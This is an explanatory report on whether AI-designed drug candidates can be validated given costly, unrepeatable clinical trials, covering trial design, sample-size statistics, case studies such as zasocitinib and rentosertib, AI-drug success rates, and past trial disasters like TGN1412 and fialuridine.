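# Can AI-generated drug candidates be validated when trials are costly, slow and cannot be rerun with later models?

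## How a new drug is tested and where AI comes in

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a treatment that a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), allows a company to sell. It begins in the laboratory and ends with clinical trials, which are experiments on people. Most treatments that enter trials fail there. In recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) has taken on a growing part of the early work. AI systems suggest which protein in the body a drug should act on, and they design molecules to act on it. Companies are now testing some of these molecules in patients. As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

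### From a target to the first human dose

A drug usually starts from a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity helps to cause a disease. For example, if researchers suspect that a particular enzyme drives the buildup of scar tissue in the lungs, they need a compound that blocks it. Traditionally, chemists screen a large collection of compounds, keep the ones that bind to the enzyme, and modify them repeatedly, because a useful drug must also avoid affecting other proteins and last long enough in the bloodstream. The compound they choose is a drug candidate, which is a specific molecule, antibody or other treatment that someone proposes to test in people.

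Preclinical tests come next, in cell cultures and in animals. They give researchers a first idea of which doses are toxic and how the body absorbs and clears the compound. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this stage takes 31 months on average and that 68% of candidates get through it.

In the United States the company must then file an Investigational New Drug application. It contains the animal results, manufacturing details, plans for the trials and any earlier human data, according to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research. FDA reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or to stop them with a "clinical hold", which is rare. Companies sent the agency's drug centre 1,210 such applications in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*.

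### The three phases

Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety and look for a suitable dose. A few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the candidate while doctors watch for side effects and measure how the drug moves through the body. For cancer drugs, the participants are patients with the cancer the drug is meant to treat.

Phase 2 trials test for early signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. They are generally too small to prove that a drug works, so companies use them to choose the dose, patients and measurements for the next round. Phase 3 trials seek to confirm the benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients, and their larger size also reveals side effects too rare to have appeared earlier. Regulators call a trial pivotal if they base approval on it, and pivotal trials are usually in Phase 3. The traditional standard for approval is two large controlled trials, though the FDA has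 approved some drugs on Phase 2 results alone. The company then submits all its evidence for review, which takes about 16 months on average in data from Sertkaya and colleagues.

Published figures for the phases differ. The table shows the FDA's round numbers beside figures from trial databases. The median trial lengths come from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which draws on records of more than 21,000 compounds. The second set of pass rates comes from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data firm Citeline that covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023.

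| Stage | Participants (FDA) | Mean participants per trial (Sertkaya and colleagues) | Median trial length (Wong and colleagues) | Share that pass (FDA) | Share that pass (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | 51 | 1.6 years | about 70% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | 235 | 2.9 years | about 33% | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 630 | 3.8 years | 25–30% | 55.0% |
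| Review | – | – | – | – | 91.8% |

"Passing" Phase 1 or Phase 2 means only that the company moved the drug to the next phase. A company may drop a safe drug because a competitor reached the market first, and Chancellor lists weak market potential among the leading reasons for stopping. The Phase 1 pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies now enrolling patients in Phase 1, looking for early hints of benefit, and stopping weak programmes sooner. A low Phase 1 pass rate can therefore reflect good management.

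### Control groups, randomisation and blinding

Patients often get better or worse without any drug. Many illnesses come and go, and people tend to join a trial when they feel bad, so on average they improve afterwards. The attention and hope that come with a trial can also make them report fewer symptoms. If sixty out of a hundred patients improve after taking a new drug, researchers can't tell from that alone how many improved because of it. They therefore compare the treated patients with a control group, made up of participants who do not get the new drug. The control group may take a placebo, which is an inactive look-alike, or an active control, which is an existing effective drug.

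The comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike at the start. If doctors chose who got the new drug, they might give it to sicker patients out of hope or to healthier ones out of caution. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance, which on average balances age, severity and even factors nobody thought to measure. Statisticians can calculate how large the remaining imbalance is likely to be. Blinding means that patients, and where possible their doctors, do not know who is taking which treatment. It matters most for outcomes that involve judgement, such as pain or mood, and much less for deaths.

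A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures, such as survival, fractures or lung capacity. Researchers fix the main endpoint in advance, because if they could choose among twenty outcomes afterwards, they would usually find one that looked good by luck. When an endpoint takes years to appear, a trial may use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as bone density does for fractures. Surrogates save a lot of time, but they can mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the theory that this would reduce deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more patients died on them than on placebo.

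### How many patients a trial needs

Because patients vary, a small trial can miss a real effect. The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real, and designers usually aim for 80% or 90%. For a trial that compares the average of some measurement in two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed is

n per group = 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

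Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurement, which describes how widely patients differ from one another, and δ is the average difference the designers expect the drug to make. The value z_α depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the conventional 5% risk, counting both directions. The value z_β depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

The formula comes from the chance variation in the difference between the two groups' averages, which has a standard error of √(2σ²/n) with n patients in each group. The trial succeeds if the observed difference is larger than z_α standard errors. For the trial to succeed with the desired power, the true difference δ must be z_β standard errors above that threshold, so δ = (z_α + z_β) √(2σ²/n). Solving for n gives the formula.

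Suppose that in the lung disease above, yearly changes in lung capacity have a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, and the company expects its drug to save 100 millilitres a year. At 90% power, the trial needs about 84 patients per group, or 168 in all. If the drug saves only 50 millilitres, the trial needs about 336 per group, or 672 in all. Halving the effect quadruples the number of patients because δ is squared in the formula. At the $53,180 per Phase 3 patient that Sertkaya and colleagues estimate (in 2018 dollars), the cost rises from about $9 million to about $36 million. The company has to guess δ before the trial starts, usually from a small Phase 2 trial. If it guesses too high, the trial can be too small to show that a working drug works.

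### How many candidates succeed, and at what cost

The pharmaceutical industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve around 12% of the candidates, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Estimates of the approval rate vary. Multiplying Chancellor's pass rates gives 6.7%, and Wong and colleagues got both 13.8% and 6.9% from the same database by counting in two ways. Some programmes in it have a Phase 1 and a Phase 3 trial on record but no Phase 2. Wong and colleagues counted the missing phase as passed to get the higher figure, and followed the older method of ignoring it to get the lower one. Comparing AI-designed drugs with the average is therefore fair only if both rates come from the same method.

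By every estimate, most drug candidates fail, and the failure rate is no lower than it was sixty years ago. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled 25 publications and found average failure rates of 89.7% in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. They attribute about 77% of failures to biology, mostly drugs that were not effective enough or not safe enough. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and they interpret the results as evidence against animal tests. The failure rates are not enough to support that conclusion, because they do not show how the same candidates would have fared under any other screening method.

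Estimates of the cost per drug vary even more, mostly because they include different things. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average for an approved drug at $173 million in direct spending, $516 million with spending on failed candidates included, and $879 million with the cost of capital added, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, started from what companies report to US financial regulators. With failures and capital included, they found a mean of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs approved in 2019, but a median of $708 million. Leaving out two drugs lowered the mean to $950 million. They also point out that a much-quoted estimate of $2.8 billion rests on costs that companies reported themselves and that outsiders cannot check.

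The cost of a Phase 3 trial depends heavily on the disease. Multiplying the average number of patients by the average cost per patient, both from Sertkaya and colleagues, gives about $34 million per trial overall, $17 million for infection drugs and $73 million for pain drugs.

### Where AI comes in

AI can enter at several of these steps. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) covers small drug companies whose use of AI was verified by IQVIA, a firm that runs trials and sells data about them. Most often, these companies used AI to design a molecule against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target itself, and a handful did both. Rentosertib, a pill for lung scarring that appears on AIAIAI.FYI's list, involved both uses. This report calls the AI system that proposed the target or the candidate, sometimes together with a physics simulation,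 the design model.

Some companies use AI to choose patients, either by picking the disease a molecule might suit or by finding the subgroup most likely to respond. Choosing patients who respond more strongly could make a trial smaller, because it increases δ in the sample-size formula. Wong and colleagues found that 10.3% of programmes that selected patients by a biomarker, a measurable biological sign such as a mutation, reached approval, compared with 5.5% of the rest. But nearly all of the biomarker programmes were in cancer, and companies may have had biomarkers mainly for the diseases they understood best.

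Finally, researchers use AI to forecast trial results. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes models trained on past trials to predict whether a new trial will succeed, based on the molecule, the target and the trial's plan. In a simulated trial, a computer forecasts the result using virtual patients. Some simulations take a month or less, according to KSL.

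So far, the measurable gain from AI is in Phase 1. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year window, well ahead of comparable programmes without AI. In Phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few have completed Phase 3 to compare. If the Phase 1 advantage holds up, it is useful because more candidates will reach Phase 2 and the usual share of them will pass. But the group is small, and Phase 2 is where most drugs are first seriously tested for whether they help patients.

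According to KSL, investors put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, and McKinsey's analysts found that the money was concentrated on molecule design, where the technology works best. Meanwhile, the median length of clinical development rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Design models can now propose candidates far faster than hospitals can test them, and each test uses up patients and money and cannot be rerun whenever a better model appears. The question is whether, and how, researchers can show under those conditions that these candidates work.

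## What it means to validate an AI-designed drug

To validate something is to show that it does what people want to use it for. Suppose a design model proposes a molecule, and years later a Phase 3 trial shows that patients who took it did better than patients on placebo. The company will say that the trial validated its drug. It may add that the trial validated its AI and, if a computer model had predicted the result, the prediction too. A drug, a way of finding drugs and a prediction have different uses, so the three claims need different amounts of evidence.

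### Candidate, method and forecast

A trial tests the candidate directly by comparing patients who take that molecule at that dose with a control group. The result doesn't depend on whether a chemist or a computer designed the molecule or someone found it by accident. To prove that an AI-designed drug works, a company can therefore run the same kind of trial as for any other drug, even if nobody understands how the design model arrived at the molecule.

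The method is the whole procedure that produced the candidate, including the design model, its data and the people who chose among its proposals. Validating the method means showing that its candidates succeed more often than those from other methods, or succeed as often and cost less to find. This is a claim about a success rate, and a single trial provides only one observation. *AI-guided ethnopharmacology for cardiovascular drug discovery* (2026), a review of AI research on plant-based heart drugs, likewise says that clinical trials validate the treatment rather than the AI model that selected it.

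An investor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much one candidate's approval or failure should change their view of a company's method. Suppose the method is either ordinary, so that 7% of the candidates it sends into trials reach approval, or good, so that 14% do. An approval is twice as likely if the method is good, so it doubles the odds that the method is good. A failure is almost as likely with a good method (86%) as with an ordinary one (93%), so it lowers those odds by only about 8%. It takes about nine failures to cancel out one approval.

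That calculation assumes that the investor hears about every candidate. If the company has tested twenty and the investor knows only that at least one succeeded, the odds rise by only a quarter, because an ordinary method would produce at least one success 77% of the time and a good method 95% of the time.

A forecast predicts a trial's result before the trial is run. If a model gives a drug a 70% chance of success and the drug succeeds, that doesn't show 70% was right, because the result would also fit a forecast of 50% or 95%. Statisticians instead check whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the trials rated at 70% succeed. Telling a true rate of 70% from one of 50% takes about 45 trials. A single trial can reveal more about a forecast of the size of a drug's effect. If a model predicts that a drug will save 100 millilitres of lung capacity a year, give or take 20,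 and a large trial measures 30, that trial shows the forecast was seriously wrong.

A forecast can also be correct about a drug that fails. A model that reliably predicted which candidates would fail would be very valuable, even if it never helped anyone design a molecule, because companies could skip trials of those candidates.

### Model validation and process validation

Companies also test design models in the laboratory, long before any trial. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, describes the difference between model validation and process validation, drawing on a 2026 Perspective article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that Andreas Bender led and Shaywitz co-wrote. Model validation checks a model's predictions against answers that researchers already know, such as which of a thousand compounds bind to a protein. Process validation checks whether using the model in a real project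 leads to better decisions. For example, the model might change which compound moves forward, or lead the team to drop a weak programme sooner.

Two models can get the same score in model validation and still differ greatly in practice. Suppose a team has 1,000 compounds, of which 10 are worth developing. A common score, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good compound above a randomly chosen bad one. Two models would both score 0.75 if Model A put five of the good compounds at the very top and scattered the other five at random through the list, while Model B spread all ten evenly through the top half.

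Which model is better depends on how the team uses it. If the team can afford to make only 20 compounds, it will take the top 20 from the list, which will include five good ones with Model A and fewer than one on average with Model B. If the team instead wants to discard the worse half of the list, Model B loses no good compounds, while Model A loses two or three.

Most tests of design models concern binding, but a molecule that binds to its target (a ligand) is still far from being a drug. It must also reach the right tissue in a sufficient amount, leave other proteins alone and change the course of the disease. According to Shaywitz, the Perspective contrasts more than a million known bioactive ligands in public databases with only thousands of marketed drugs. A design model could therefore become extremely good at producing ligands without leading to many more marketed drugs.

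The Perspective also concludes that improving clinical success around Phase 2 would matter most. Chancellor's pass rates partly explain why. Adding ten percentage points to the Phase 2 rate of 28% would raise the overall approval rate by 36%, while adding ten points in Phase 1 would raise it by 21%. Yet much AI work concentrates on finding ligands, because researchers have plenty of labelled data for that task.

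Model validation is still worth doing because it is quick and cheap, and a model that can't reproduce known answers is unlikely to help with unknown ones. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* (2026), a review of AI in cancer research, recommends that researchers first test a model on held-back parts of its own data, then on older data from elsewhere, then in new experiments, and finally in clinical studies at several hospitals. The review reports that most validation stops at the early steps. It found little independent evidence that AI raises the share of cancer drugs that get from the first human trial to approval.

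A company could carry out some process validation without any patients. The design model could choose half of the compounds that the company's laboratory makes each month, and chemists working without the model could choose the other half. Colleagues who did not know who had chosen each compound would test them all, and the company could compare how many in each half met the project's requirements. This would take months rather than years, and it would show whether the model helps the company reach a candidate. Testing the claim about the method, that its candidates help more patients, would still take many clinical results.

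### Zasocitinib: a known target

Zasocitinib is closest to becoming the field's first approved drug, and it shows how much a successful trial can leave unresolved. It is a once-daily pill for plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals inside immune cells. The startup Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with Schrödinger, a chemistry software company. The Japanese company Takeda then bought it for $4 billion in guaranteed cash, according to BioPharma Dive.

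Nimbus chose TYK2 as its target without AI. *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's own magazine, Extrapolations, explains that Nimbus looked for targets with known structures and existing genetic or clinical evidence. TYK2 met these conditions in 2011. The hard part was making a drug selective for TYK2, which belongs to a family of four enzymes whose main binding sites are almost identical. Drugs that also block the other three (JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3) can cause heart problems and blood clots.

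The team's main tool was free energy perturbation, a physics simulation that estimates how much more tightly one compound binds than a similar one. The software gradually turns compound A into compound B, once inside the protein's binding site and once in water, and calculates the change in free energy each time. The difference between the two results, ΔΔG, gives the ratio of the binding strengths:

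K_B / K_A = exp(ΔΔG / RT)

Here K is the dissociation constant, which is lower for tighter binding, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. If ΔΔG is −1.4 kilocalories per mole, B binds about ten times as tightly as A. The chemists ran the calculation for TYK2 and its relatives, and looked for compounds that would bind TYK2 but not the others.

Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024) reports that the team drew up 4,000 molecules, scored them by simulation, made 46 and found that nine met the project's requirements. Around the same time, scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb reported that a drug could block TYK2 selectively by binding to a different part of the enzyme, its regulatory site. Nimbus gave up its first candidate and started again with that site. A computer screen of 2.4 million commercially available compounds produced three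 promising families, and the chemists chose one partly because it resembled the structure that Bristol Myers Squibb had published. They had a new candidate within two years. Takeda's Graham Heap said in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* that it bound TYK2 about 1.7 million times more strongly than JAK1 in laboratory tests.

Takeda tested its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, in two pivotal trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo, according to Practical Dermatology. *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) reports that more than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60. The FDA plans to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in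 Q1* (2026).

A difference of almost 60 percentage points in two large trials leaves no reasonable doubt that zasocitinib works, but it is much weaker evidence for the method used to design it. Biologists already had good reason to think that blocking TYK2 would help, and the FDA approved Bristol Myers Squibb's TYK2 drug Sotyktu for psoriasis in 2022, while zasocitinib was still in Phase 2. A well-made TYK2 blocker from any source would have had a good chance of working.

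The simulation contributed to the quality of the molecule and the speed of finding it, and the Phase 3 trials did not directly measure either. Zasocitinib's win over Sotyktu in a head-to-head trial is better evidence of the molecule's quality, because both drugs act on the same site. But Nimbus had no second team for comparison that worked on the problem without the software. Extrapolations estimates that testing the more than 13,000 simulated compounds in the laboratory would have taken over five years. That overstates the time saved, because chemists without a simulation would have made far fewer compounds and chosen them by experience.

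### Rentosertib: a new target

Rentosertib tests more of the design model. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and steadily reduces how much air they hold. Insilico Medicine used generative AI both to choose the target, a protein named TNIK, and to design the molecule. One of the trial's lead investigators, cited by AIAIAI.FYI, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If the drug works, prior knowledge of the target can't explain its success the way it can explain zasocitinib's.

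The evidence so far comes from a Phase 2a trial, a small early test for signs of benefit, with 71 patients over 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the top dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. This difference of 118.7 millilitres would matter a lot to patients if it lasted.

The trial divided its patients among placebo and three dosing schedules, so each group had only about 18 people. If changes in lung capacity have a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, as in the earlier sample-size example, the difference between two groups of 18 would have a standard error of √(2 × 200² / 18), or about 67 millilitres. The 95% range for the true difference would then run from about −12 to 249 millilitres. The result is encouraging but compatible with either a large benefit or none.

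A small trial can find common side effects, help the company choose a dose and show whether a bigger trial is worth the money. It can't measure the benefit precisely, and its estimate is likely to be too high, because companies continue with drugs whose early results look good, and some of those results are partly luck. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Patients may improve for a while and then decline as fast as before, and nobody knows yet whether rentosertib slows the scarring long term.

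Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. It plans to treat about 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. If the trial splits its patients evenly between drug and placebo, and the standard deviation is again 200 millilitres, it has 90% power to detect a difference of about 72 millilitres. The trial would therefore probably detect the benefit even if the drug were a good deal weaker than it looked in Phase 2a.

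Success in Phase 3 would validate the candidate and strongly support the idea that TNIK drives scarring in human lungs. It would also be stronger evidence for the method than zasocitinib's success, because a model that only repackaged existing knowledge would have been less likely to pick TNIK, though it would still be only one result. Santoro (2026) reports that Insilico needed $2.6 million and about eighteen months, instead of the usual four to six years, to get from a target to a candidate ready for its first safety tests. Those savings are real whatever happens in Phase 3, but they would be worth much less if candidates from this method failed more often than others.

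### Drugs that failed

Several AI companies have had clinical failures. Recursion, one of the best-known, stopped its leading AI-discovered programme in 2025 after early signs of benefit failed to hold up, according to Santoro. Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) reports that VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI, did not get past an early-stage trial. BenevolentAI laid off 180 people after its own clinical failures, according to Century of Bio's *Machine brains and their discontents*. BenevolentAI and another startup, Atomwise, then changed strategy, according to Timmerman Report's *Rebooting AI in Drug Discovery on the Slope of Enlightenment*.

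These cases are weak evidence against AI methods, because most drugs fail no matter who designs them. But they do refute the strongest marketing claims. If AI had solved the problem of choosing what to test, several prominent companies would not have lost their leading drugs within a few years.

The failures could teach researchers more if they knew why each drug failed. The company may have chosen a target that has little to do with the disease. Or the target may have been right, but too little of the drug reached the tissue or the trial enrolled the wrong patients. Shaywitz notes that Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro and believes that wrong targets are the main problem, also acknowledges the other causes. A trial can separate some of these causes by measuring whether the drug blocked its target in patients. If it did and they got no better, the target was probably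 wrong, and the company can correct whatever led to that choice. Without that measurement, the company loses years of work and learns very little about its design model.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

To judge methods, researchers must count results across many drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group published the best-known count in 2024. Meier, Markey and van Langen, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, describe it as a first analysis of the pipelines of "AI-native" biotech companies. As Santoro summarises it, 80–90% of about two dozen molecules passed Phase 1, against a historical average of about half, and about 40% passed Phase 2, roughly the usual rate. The group estimated that a drug's chance of getting from Phase 1 to market would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%, assuming AI-discovered drugs did as well as others in Phase 3.

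The Phase 1 result is too large to put down to chance. If 21 of 24 molecules passed, the 95% range for the true success rate would be about 68% to 97%, well above one half. The Phase 2 figure is based on only about ten molecules, of which four succeeded. That gives a 95% range of about 12% to 74%, so the true rate could be a third of the average or almost twice the average.

The number of results that would settle the matter follows from a version of the earlier sample-size formula. Let p₀ be the historical success rate and p₁ the rate that AI-discovered drugs really have. With the same z-values as before, the number of Phase 2 results needed is

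n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

For a historical rate of 40%, a true rate of 60% and a power of 80%, this is (1.96 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.2², or about 47. If the true rate is 50%, it is about 190. The table also gives the number for a stricter comparison, in which researchers count a new group of ordinary drugs as well, rather than relying on the historical rate.

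| True Phase 2 success rate of AI-discovered drugs | Results needed if 40% is certain for other drugs | Results needed in each group if researchers must count both |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 20 | about 40 |
| 60% | about 47 | about 94 |
| 50% | about 190 | about 384 |
| 45% | about 760 | about 1,530 |

An improvement from 40% to 50% would be very valuable, since a quarter more drugs would get through the stage where most of them fail. But at ten Phase 2 results a year, confirming it would take 19 years. Companies also use different models, data and teams, so pooled results describe an average of many AI methods. To show that one company's method is better, all 190 results would have to come from that method, and few companies will ever test that many drugs.

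Roland's report for IQVIA, the source of the 75% Phase 1 pass rate, is more recent and in some ways more careful, because it compares verified AI programmes with other programmes at small companies instead of with the whole industry. Roland also concludes that the Phase 1 gain looks genuine, because the Phase 2 success rate did not drop. It would have dropped if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase 1, since those drugs would then fail in Phase 2.

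The logic is sound, but the cohort, which Roland calls relatively small, may not be able to show such a drop. Suppose 100 ordinary candidates enter Phase 1. At Chancellor's rates, about 47 pass, and 28% of those, or 13, pass Phase 2. Now suppose 75 of 100 AI-designed candidates pass Phase 1, but the extra 28 all fail Phase 2. There would still be 13 successes in Phase 2, but out of 75, or about 18%. Researchers would need about 135 Phase 2 results to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference between 28% and 18%. An "on par" result from a small group therefore can't rule out this possibility.

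In both studies, AI-designed drugs do better in Phase 1 but no better in Phase 2. Santoro's explanation is that AI improves the chemistry. Whether a molecule is stable, binds its target and is tolerated by the body depends largely on chemistry and physics, where the rules are firm and data are plentiful. That helps in Phase 1, where safety matters most. Phase 2 depends more on whether blocking the target helps patients, and researchers only partly understand the biology behind that. This fits the data, but there are other possible explanations. AI companies may have chosen targets whose safety older drugs had already shown. And since passing Phase 1 only means that the company decided to continue, a startup whose investors expect results may go ahead with a drug that a large company would have dropped.

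*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and that the Perspective by Bender and colleagues calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". That is fair given the evidence to date, but the evidence does not show that AI has failed to improve Phase 2 success rates, because an improvement of ten percentage points would not be detectable in it.

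### Which drugs count as AI-discovered

All of these rates depend on which drugs are counted, and people in the industry disagree about that. Zasocitinib is the clearest example. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus combined physics simulation with machine learning, and that its head of research, Peter Tummino, objected to the phrase "first AI-approved drug" when speaking to the trade publication PharmaVoice. Schrödinger attributes the design to physics simulation and does not mention AI or machine learning. The abstract of the 2023 discovery paper, reproduced in RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of the TYK2 pseudokinase domain in complex with TAK-279*, contains the phrase "computationally enabled". But Heap, who runs the programme at Takeda, describes the design as AI-assisted.

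A physics simulation calculates from known laws how atoms attract and repel each other, and chemists used such simulations long before the current wave of AI. A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data, and it can go badly wrong on molecules unlike those it learned from. A drug that came mostly from physics simulation, such as zasocitinib, therefore provides little evidence about whether machine learning produces better drugs, though it does count as evidence about whether heavy use of computers does.

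Other drugs fall in between. Generate Biomedicines reports that it used AI to optimise GB-0895, an asthma antibody now in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, so that it binds more tightly and lasts longer in the body. An approved asthma antibody already blocks the same target, TSLP. Under the loosest definition, almost any drug would count as AI-designed. Andrew Radin, who co-founded Aria Pharmaceuticals, complained to Drug Discovery News that "AI" had become almost meaningless as a label. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also counts as AI, and somebody has surely used it at some point in developing most drugs.

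With so few results, the choice of which drugs count as AI-designed can change the success rate as much as any real effect could. Four successes in ten Phase 2 trials is a rate of 40%. Including one borderline AI drug that succeeded raises it to 45%, while including three that failed instead lowers it to 31%. Companies also have reason to promote the AI label before the results, when it attracts investors, but little reason to stress it after a drug fails. Verifying each programme, as IQVIA does, partly addresses this. It would be better to record how each drug originated before its first trial, when nobody knows the result.

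The choice of targets also distorts the comparison. Evidence that a target causes a disease in people substantially raises a drug's chance of success, and many companies pursue the same targets that have such evidence. According to Koller, cited by Shaywitz, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The largest share of the programmes Roland studied likewise used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target.

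Suppose that drugs for known targets pass Phase 2 half of the time, drugs for new targets pass a quarter of the time, and 60% of drugs are for known targets. The average pass rate is 40%. A group of AI companies that aims 90% of its drugs at known targets would reach 47.5%, even if its design models were no better than ordinary chemists. That gain of 7.5 percentage points would come entirely from the choice of targets, and confirming an improvement of about that size would take hundreds of trials.

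The error can also go the other way. If AI companies aimed only 30% of their drugs at known targets and the rest at new ones, the same ordinary skill would give them a pass rate of 32.5%, and critics would conclude that AI makes drugs worse. A fair study would therefore match each AI-designed drug with drugs designed without AI for the same disease, at the same phase and with similar earlier evidence for the target. Matching shrinks the sample, because drugs without a good match drop out, and there are already very few AI-designed drugs.

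## Why there is no safe copy of a patient to test on

Researchers need clinical trials to judge AI-designed drugs because no earlier test reliably shows whether a drug will help patients. Software developers, by contrast, can test new programs in a sandbox, a test setting where failure harms no one, they can repeat runs as often as they like, and results carry over to real use.

A developer who wants to change a bank's payment program can first copy it to a separate computer, fill the copy with invented accounts and test the change there. If the new version wipes out every account, no customer loses money. The developer can restore the accounts and repeat the test a thousand times overnight. The results carry over to the real system because the copy runs the same code on the same kind of machine. Real customers will still do things the testers didn't think of, but the developer can usually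 bring back the old version within minutes.

Biologists don't know the state of a human body in enough detail to copy it, and a patient who has taken a drug can't go back to the day before and try another. Researchers therefore have to choose between testing on something simpler than a patient, which is safer but less accurate, and testing on a living person, which is more accurate but can harm them. Murphy (2026), in *AI Drug Discovery Is Revealing The Preclinical Bottleneck*, borrows a programmers' joke to describe the result, saying that the drug industry tests its code "in production", meaning on the people who will use it.

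### Two trials that followed reassuring tests

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six men received the antibody and two received salt water, with ten minutes between infusions. Within 90 minutes all six treated men had a violent immune reaction, and within 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All of them survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so most of the group had been dosed before anyone felt ill.

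The dose had looked very cautious. Sims sets out the calculation in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without harm, which is equivalent to 16 milligrams per kilogram in humans after adjusting for body size. Guidelines called for dividing that by at least 10, and the company divided it by 160 to get 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

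Sims then calculated the dose from the drug's action instead. The antibody binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, and the share of receptors it occupies is roughly

occupancy = C / (C + K)

Here C is the antibody's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors, which is 1.88 nanomolar for TGN1412. For a 70-kilogram man, the trial dose was 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of plasma, or 18.7 nanomolar, which gives an occupancy of about 90%. The first dose ever given to a person was therefore enough to produce close to the drug's largest possible effect. Sims suggests that the first dose of a drug that switches a receptor on should occupy less than 10% of the receptors. For TGN1412 that means 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the men received.

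The monkeys were misleading because their T cells did not respond to the antibody. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of CD28, where the antibody binds, was identical in humans and in 25 monkeys, and that the antibody attached equally well to T cells from both. The monkey cells probably did not respond because effector memory T cells carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. Checking the binding site, which seemed the obvious way to choose a suitable animal, could not have revealed this difference.

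The harm from fialuridine, a pill for hepatitis B, took months to appear. In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 patients at 0.1 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, planning to treat them for six months. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) reports that side effects were fairly mild for the first eight weeks, while the amount of virus in the patients' blood fell steeply. In the thirteenth week one patient went to hospital with liver failure, 17 days after stopping the drug. The doctors told the other patients to stop, but six more became severely ill over the following weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived with liver transplants.

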